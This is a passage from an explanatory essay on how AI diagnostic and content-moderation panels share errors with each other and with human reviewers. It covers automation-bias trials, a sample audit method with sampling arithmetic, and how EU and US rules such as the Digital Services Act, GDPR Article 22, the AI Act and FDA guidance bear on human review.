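For example, a moderator who has to clear 1,000 posts in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. That is long enough to read the woman's post about Pride and the AI's label, "hate speech", but probably not to look through her profile and her friends' replies. The moderator might uphold the label without seeing the best evidence against it. A platform could measure this effect by hiding the AI's verdict from randomly chosen moderators, giving some of them smaller quotas, and comparing how many wrongful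 removals each group catches.

### Errors that people and models share

A reviewer who never sees the AI's answer can still make the same mistake. In breast screening, for instance, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. Errors can fall on the same cases even if doctors and models fail for different reasons, as Amoei and colleagues argue. Fatigue and recently seen cases can mislead a doctor, while a model may invent facts or change its answer when it gets the same information in a different order.

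People may be a better check on a model than another model is. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison of physicians and models on 2,133 written cases. The models' errors were more like each other than like the physicians' errors.

They recommend that each hospital measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts a model. Doctors diagnose the cases without AI, the model receives the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference answer. The researchers illustrate this with 1,000 invented cases:

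| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 845 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong | 80 | 15 |

The doctor is wrong on 95 cases and the model on 75. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about seven cases, but they are both wrong on 15. An error correlation of only about 0.10 is enough to double the number of shared errors.

Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it shares more errors with the doctor than, for example, 1.2 times the number expected by chance. This limit may be too strict, because the model in their example was right on 80 of the doctor's 95 errors and could still be useful. The limit is also hard to test, because smaller samples leave too much uncertainty. They calculate that even a doctor and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The proposal is conceptual, and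 they know of no hospital that has published a count of shared errors for its own cases.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Amoei and colleagues also want doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the model's. If the two differ, a second clinician should judge the case independently.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, is the best direct test of whether clinicians do better when they see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Compared with clinicians who used conventional resources, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. These averages do not show which order protects doctors better when the AI is wrong.

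Judging first does not prevent automation bias. In the voice-box study, some clinicians made their own assessments first and still ended up making the model's mistake. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found the same with 46 physicians who answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 errors but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of 48 decisions.

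The doctor's first judgment is still worth recording. If the hospital stores only the final answer, it can't tell a doctor who gave in to the panel from one who agreed with it from the start. Storing both answers lets the hospital send a case to a second clinician when the doctor has switched to the panel's answer.

The model should not see the doctor's answer either. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from Everett's trial, in which the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

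### What to show the reviewer

Zhu and colleagues found in their audit that panels can hide dissent and unsupported claims. They therefore recommend a display that shows clinicians the panel's votes, the dissenting agents' reasons, any unresolved contradictions, changes between rounds, and the evidence behind each claim, along with the final answer. They also advise clinicians to treat a unanimous answer as a preliminary hypothesis. The audit did not test this display on clinicians, but other experiments are relevant to parts of it.

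A vote count can show that a system dissented, but when the panel is unanimous, the count may only make the answer more persuasive. Mishra and colleagues therefore suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for reliability. Showing the votes cast before discussion would also reveal whether a unanimous panel was divided at first.

Disagreement in large panels can also cause needless alarm. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A reviewer who treated every such split as a warning would waste much of her time.

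Dissenting reasons are more promising, given the experiment with deceptive reviews. If no agent dissents, a designated dissenter such as the Catfish Agent could supply the argument. A list of alternative diagnoses is a poor substitute for that argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis and about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked without AI.

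The sources an AI cites can also mislead reviewers. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who were right at first gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer, but in two of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the cases with persuasive citations may have been harder. But the AI had chosen the sources, so a reviewer also needs the original scan or post, which the AI has not filtered.

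Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on the average accuracy rating from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

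This is good evidence that a warning can help, but the researchers planted the errors, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all three raters shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light could be green even though the answer was wrong.

### The cost of review, and when to leave the decision to the machine

Judging first takes time because a doctor has to work through every case unaided. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 physicians in which those without AI averaged 565 seconds per case. At that pace, the 1,000 cases in the audit example would take about 157 hours, and second opinions on the 140 disputed cases would take another 22 hours.

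Human review can also make decisions worse. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model in Goh's trial scored 16 percentage points higher on its own than physicians using conventional resources. Access to the model raised physicians' median score only from 74% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the used-car experiment, participants rejected the AI's correct advice more than twice as often as its wrong advice. They decided correctly 62% to 67% of the time, depending on what they saw, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time. When an AI is more accurate than its reviewers and they cannot tell when it is wrong, letting it decide produces fewer errors.

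But a reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still be useful if she errs on different cases. In the audit example, the model alone makes 75 errors and the doctor alone makes 95, but they share only 15. If a second clinician settles the 140 disputed cases and gets 80% of them right, she makes 28 errors, which brings the total to 43 with the shared ones. The second clinician needs to get only 57% of the disputed cases right to match the model alone, though even that could be difficult because disputed cases are probably harder than average. If the doctor and the model chose the same wrong diagnosis in the 15 shared errors, the second clinician wouldn't see those cases, so the hospital would still need random checks of agreed cases.

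A platform can make a similar calculation for rules with clear answers, such as a ban on copies of a known illegal image. When people dispute what a rule means, a machine's lower error rate may show only that it has learned the platform's labels well. A moderator who knows how gay people use a reclaimed slur could recognise that a post containing it has been wrongly labelled, but she can keep the post up only if she has the authority to overrule the label.

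## Audits and legal duties for high-stakes use

A hospital or platform can find out how often its AI systems make the same mistake only by checking some of the cases where they agreed. Several laws require related checks, but none of those described here expressly requires this one.

Software engineers have encountered the same problem. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

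### An audit that can find shared error

Amoei and colleagues designed their audit for one doctor and one model, but it extends easily to a panel of AI systems:

1. Record each system's version and its own answer before any discussion, along with the panel's final answer.
2. Draw cases at random from everything the panel judged, including unanimous cases and posts that nobody appealed.
3. Obtain an answer from outside the panel for every case drawn.
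4. Count the cases that every system got wrong, note how often they gave the same wrong answer, and compare both counts with what independent errors would produce.
5. Repeat the count for each patient group or language, and for serious and minor errors.
6. Run the audit again after every significant update to any of the systems.

The third step is the hardest. A biopsy will usually show whether a panel was right to diagnose a tumour, but nobody orders one when the panel finds nothing, so the hospital has to follow those patients, perhaps for a year, to see who falls ill. Where no test or follow-up can show whether the panel was right, doctors who have not seen its answer can judge the original records. These doctors may share some of the models' mistakes, so test results and follow-up are better evidence when they exist.

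In a moderation audit, reviewers who know the platform's rules and can see the author's profile and the replies should decide whether the rules allow a post. People from the affected community can then judge separately whether the rules themselves are reasonable. When reviewers disagree, the audit should list the post as disputed rather than treat a narrow majority's answer as correct.

A panel that misses a collapsed lung does more harm than one that misses a harmless cyst. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to set a separate, stricter limit for shared errors that could cause serious harm, and to set it before they see the results. If such harm arises in about 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 cases would contain only about ten examples, which is enough to notice a problem but too few to measure it precisely.

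Asking models about both a claim and its opposite can help a hospital choose which systems to audit first, but it cannot replace checking their judgments against answers from an outside source.

### Why disputed cases are not enough

Suppose a diagnostic panel judges 10,000 cases in a year. Its members agree on 9,000 and are wrong on 3% of those, or 270. They split on the other 1,000, and the panel's final answer is wrong on 30% of those, or 300. An auditor who reviews every split case will find those 300 errors but none of the 270 in the cases where the panel agreed.

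Complaints have a similar gap, because people complain only if they suspect a mistake. A patient whom the panel wrongly classifies as healthy may suspect nothing until she gets worse. A user whose post is removed can appeal, but the target of an insult that the moderators missed may never see it.

Auditing a random sample of the cases on which the AI systems agree would reveal the problem at modest cost. The auditor should expect about nine errors in 300 such cases. If the auditor found nine, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would be about 1.6% to 5.6%.

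If the auditor finds no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate is probably below 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after n cases without an error is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

Small groups need their own samples. If a group accounts for 5% of the cases on which the panel agreed, a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 from that group. Even if the panel is wrong about 10% of the group's cases, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the sample will contain none of those errors. The auditor should therefore draw, say, 300 cases from that group and 300 from everyone else.

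The overall error rate has to reflect the groups' real sizes. If the small group makes up 5% of the total and the audit finds errors in 10% of that group and 2.6% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2.6%, or about 3%. A simple average of the two rates would give 6.3%.

### Checking again after an update

An update can improve one model and still make the panel worse. Suppose a hospital orders more tests whenever either of two models finds a disease. Each model misses 100 of 1,000 patients with the disease, and the two have ten misses in common. An update cuts the second model's misses to 60, but 50 of those are patients the first model also misses. The hospital now overlooks 50 patients instead of ten.

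Amoei and colleagues call a similar change between a doctor and a model "complementarity drift". They recommend that hospitals use the purchase contract to secure the rights to test a model silently before using it and to access the logs needed for the audit. They also want a named person to have the power to pause the system.

Rerunning old cases with known answers is a quick first test of a model update. The auditor still needs new cases, because the developer may have trained the model on the old ones or adjusted it until it passed.

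### Whom the rules bind, and from when

Seven sets of rules are relevant to these audits and to human review. In the table, FDA stands for the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Companies that host users' content, with exemptions for small ones | 17 February 2024, earlier for the largest platforms |
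| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Organisations that make automated decisions about people | 25 May 2018 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Mainly manufacturers, including makers of diagnostic software | 26 May 2021 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and professional users of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| FDA guidance on decision-support software | Nobody directly; it explains how the agency reads a 2016 law | 6 January 2026 |
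| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers | 1 January 2025 |
| Texas's SB 1188 | Health professionals who use AI in diagnosis | 1 September 2025 |

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post or closes an account to explain why. The platform must give the facts and the rule it relied on, disclose any use of automation, and describe how to challenge the decision. It does not have to disclose how many AI systems judged the post or whether they were copies of one model.

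Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not decide it "solely on the basis of automated means". Adding more AI systems does not meet this requirement, so the rule is the Act's most direct protection against an error that several systems share. It did not help the Toronto woman whose appeal Meta rejected within minutes, because the Act protects users in the EU.

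The Act does not specify how long the staff must spend on a complaint or whether they must judge the post before seeing the AI's verdict, so their review may not be independent.

Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. Its members do not work for the platform, so they are better placed to notice an error that the platform's systems share. But they see only the cases that users bring, and they cannot force the platform to follow their decisions.

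The Act also requires most platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate at least once a year. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, objected that "accuracy" is a poor measure when violations are rare, because a program that never flags anything would score well. They also pointed out that the Act does not specify which posts to test the systems on or who decides the right answers.

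*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) addressed part of this objection with a standard template, which platforms have had to use since 1 July 2025. Besides accuracy, they must report precision (the share of removals that were correct) and recall (the share of violations that the system caught). The largest platforms must also break down the figures by official EU language. Platforms still choose their own test data and methods, and need to describe differences between demographic groups only "where possible".

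Platforms report these figures separately for each type of moderation system, so they cannot show when different systems make the same error. The Act lets the Commission set the template's content, so the Commission could probably add a line for shared errors without new legislation.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year the risks that their services pose to free expression, equal treatment and other rights, taking their moderation systems into account. They must pay for a yearly independent audit and give the auditors access to the relevant data. The risk assessment could reasonably cover mistakes that several systems repeat, because it concerns the service as a whole. But the auditors check whether the platform meets its legal duties, which don't include counting these shared mistakes.

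### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the organisation must still let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data.

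Like the rule on complaints, Article 22 of the GDPR concerns the decision rather than any one system, so a decision made by three agreeing models is as automated as a decision made by one. A permanent ban could count as a significant effect for someone who earns her living through the account, but the removal of a single post probably would not.

A token human signature may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that computes a credit score can itself be making an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A court could apply similar reasoning to a diagnostic panel whose answers doctors almost always accept, but it would have to decide how far the credit ruling extends to medicine. Article 22 does not require anyone to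 measure errors, including shared ones.

### Medical software in the EU

The Medical Device Regulation treats most software that informs diagnosis or treatment as at least a medium-risk device. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence, approval from an outside certification body and a plan for monitoring the product after sale.

If a manufacturer intends a device for use with other devices, the Regulation requires the whole combination to be safe. This should cover a panel that a company sells as one product, or a model that it markets as a second reader for a particular system. It is less clear who is responsible for the combination when a hospital buys three separate products and writes its own program to count their votes. The hospital may then have made a device itself, which the Regulation allows for in-house use under certain conditions.

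The Regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce the risks from a "single fault condition" in software, meaning the failure of one protective measure or one part. An error shared by three models is a different problem, because every part may be working as designed.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI, including most AI that needs outside approval as a medical device. Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments are now in force. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Medical devices fall under the later date, according to ITCKO's *EU AI Omnibus*. The Act's list of stand-alone uses includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, but not ordinary content moderation.

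Article 14, on human oversight, is among the postponed provisions. Developers will have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an answer. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Article 14 does not require those people to form their own view before seeing the system's answer, or to check cases on which several models agree.

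The Act also requires developers to state how accurate a high-risk system is. For a panel sold as one system, that figure would include unanimous errors but not show how many there were. If the hospital combines separate products, each developer reports only on its own product.

The Act requires a developer's technical documents to describe how the system interacts with other AI systems, and requires monitoring after sale to include an analysis of such interaction "where relevant". These duties could cover agents that persuade each other of a wrong diagnosis. But two models that make the same mistake without exchanging data may not count as interacting.

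### Federal and state rules in the United States

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software the agency does not regulate as a medical device. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and software must meet four conditions to qualify. One condition excludes software that analyses medical images, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). A panel that reads X-rays is therefore a device, but one that works only from written notes might be exempt.

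Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes another condition, that a professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, which is meant to keep doctors from relying mainly on the software. It does not require the recommendation to be correct. A panel that gave a detailed, well-sourced explanation for a unanimous error might meet the condition, and the trials of automation bias suggest that many doctors would accept the explanation.

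Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA issued the revised guidance without seeking public comment, and that the guidance does not specifically mention AI. A day later, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

AI products that count as devices normally need FDA review before sale. During that review, a manufacturer can also ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes, including how it will test each one. Such a plan would be a good place to require a new count of joint errors after every update. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. Amoei and colleagues found that neither this draft nor the World Health Organization's guidance includes a method for hospitals to measure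 the errors that their doctors share with a model. They also know of no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires such a measurement.

State laws mostly require a person to take part. California's SB 1120 covers insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on those grounds, so agreement among several models is not enough. Insurers must also review their tools periodically to improve accuracy. The law covers payment decisions, not the original diagnosis. In Texas, SB 1188 requires professionals who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients that they use AI, but neither law requires anyone to count the errors that models share.

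### What the EFF and the Oversight Board propose

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, accepts that platforms will keep using automation. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, set out its eight recommendations, six for companies and two for lawmakers. Companies should:

- use automation to help human moderators, not replace them
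- disclose when and how they use it
- audit it regularly for bias, especially in languages with little training data, for marginalised groups and in conflict zones
- let users appeal and explain the context, with people promptly deciding the appeals
- assess how their decisions affect human rights and publish the results
- hold outside vendors to the same standards.

Lawmakers should not pass laws that in effect force platforms to automate, or dictate technical designs that favour or disfavour particular speech.

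The EFF does not mention shared errors, but its proposal on appeals would have a person review the first system's mistake before the decision is final. Its recommendation on vendors also matters when several platforms buy the same model. The audits could find shared errors only if they included posts that nobody appealed and compared the systems' answers post by post.

The Oversight Board gives automation a larger role in appeals. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its June decision on threats against a journalist, states that an appeal is not effective if it sends the same information through the same automated process. The Board wants companies to use AI to improve reviews but give priority to human review "in edge cases". These are guiding principles for the industry rather than formal recommendations to Meta.

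If a platform identifies edge cases by looking for posts on which its models disagree or have low confidence, it will miss mistakes that the models make unanimously and with high confidence. The EFF's version avoids this problem for cases that users appeal. A platform that follows the Board's approach would also need people to review a random sample of the appeals on which its models agreed with high confidence.

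In its 2024 paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Oversight Board calls for continual checks on how systems treat the users most at risk, and warns against relying on tests that are mostly in English. In one of its examples, software removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples. Meta improved the software at the Board's request. In one 30-day period in 2023, the change helped send 2,500 more posts to human reviewers instead of straight to removal.

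In March 2026, Aswad and colleagues, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, called for independent oversight and regular audits of how Meta's new models perform. The Board is now preparing guidance for the industry, based partly on confidential early access to Meta's new system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks the public how companies should test and audit such systems and when they should send posts to human reviewers. Counting the errors that AI moderators share would fit that request well.

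### Cost, privacy and delay

In Checkstep's *Who Watches the Automated Watchmen*, a former Meta moderator objects that the volume of posts makes automation unavoidable. The moderator's team received over a million reports a day about nudity alone. At 29 seconds each, the pace in the earlier example, reading them would take about 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, though Checkstep has an interest in this argument because it sells moderation software.

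The objection is much weaker against sampling. If two reviewers each spent five minutes on each of 3,000 posts, the audit would take 500 hours. Human review of every appeal falls somewhere in between, and the workload depends on how many people appeal. *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), counts faster appeals and finding systematic errors among the most promising uses of language models. But an AI that speeds up appeals should not also be the only check on whether they were decided correctly.

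Privacy makes it harder to measure errors by group, because an auditor may need to know a patient's ethnicity or a user's sexual orientation, which EU law protects as sensitive data. Orrick reports that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act widened the legal basis for using personal data in some efforts to detect bias. This may help some developers, but it does not permit a platform to guess which of its users are gay. A moderation audit can often avoid the problem if it sorts posts by language, dialect or the group they mention, without identifying the author. That would work for the post about Pride, but it would miss bias that depends on who the author is.

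Delay can harm people on both sides of a decision. The Oversight Board found that slow review had exposed the threatened journalist to "intolerable risk". A platform can limit this harm by hiding a credible threat immediately and having a person check the decision soon afterwards. Audits do not delay individual decisions because they examine them later, but the audit results may themselves come late. If a hospital follows patients for a year to find missed diseases, it may have replaced the model by the time it learns how often the panel was wrong.
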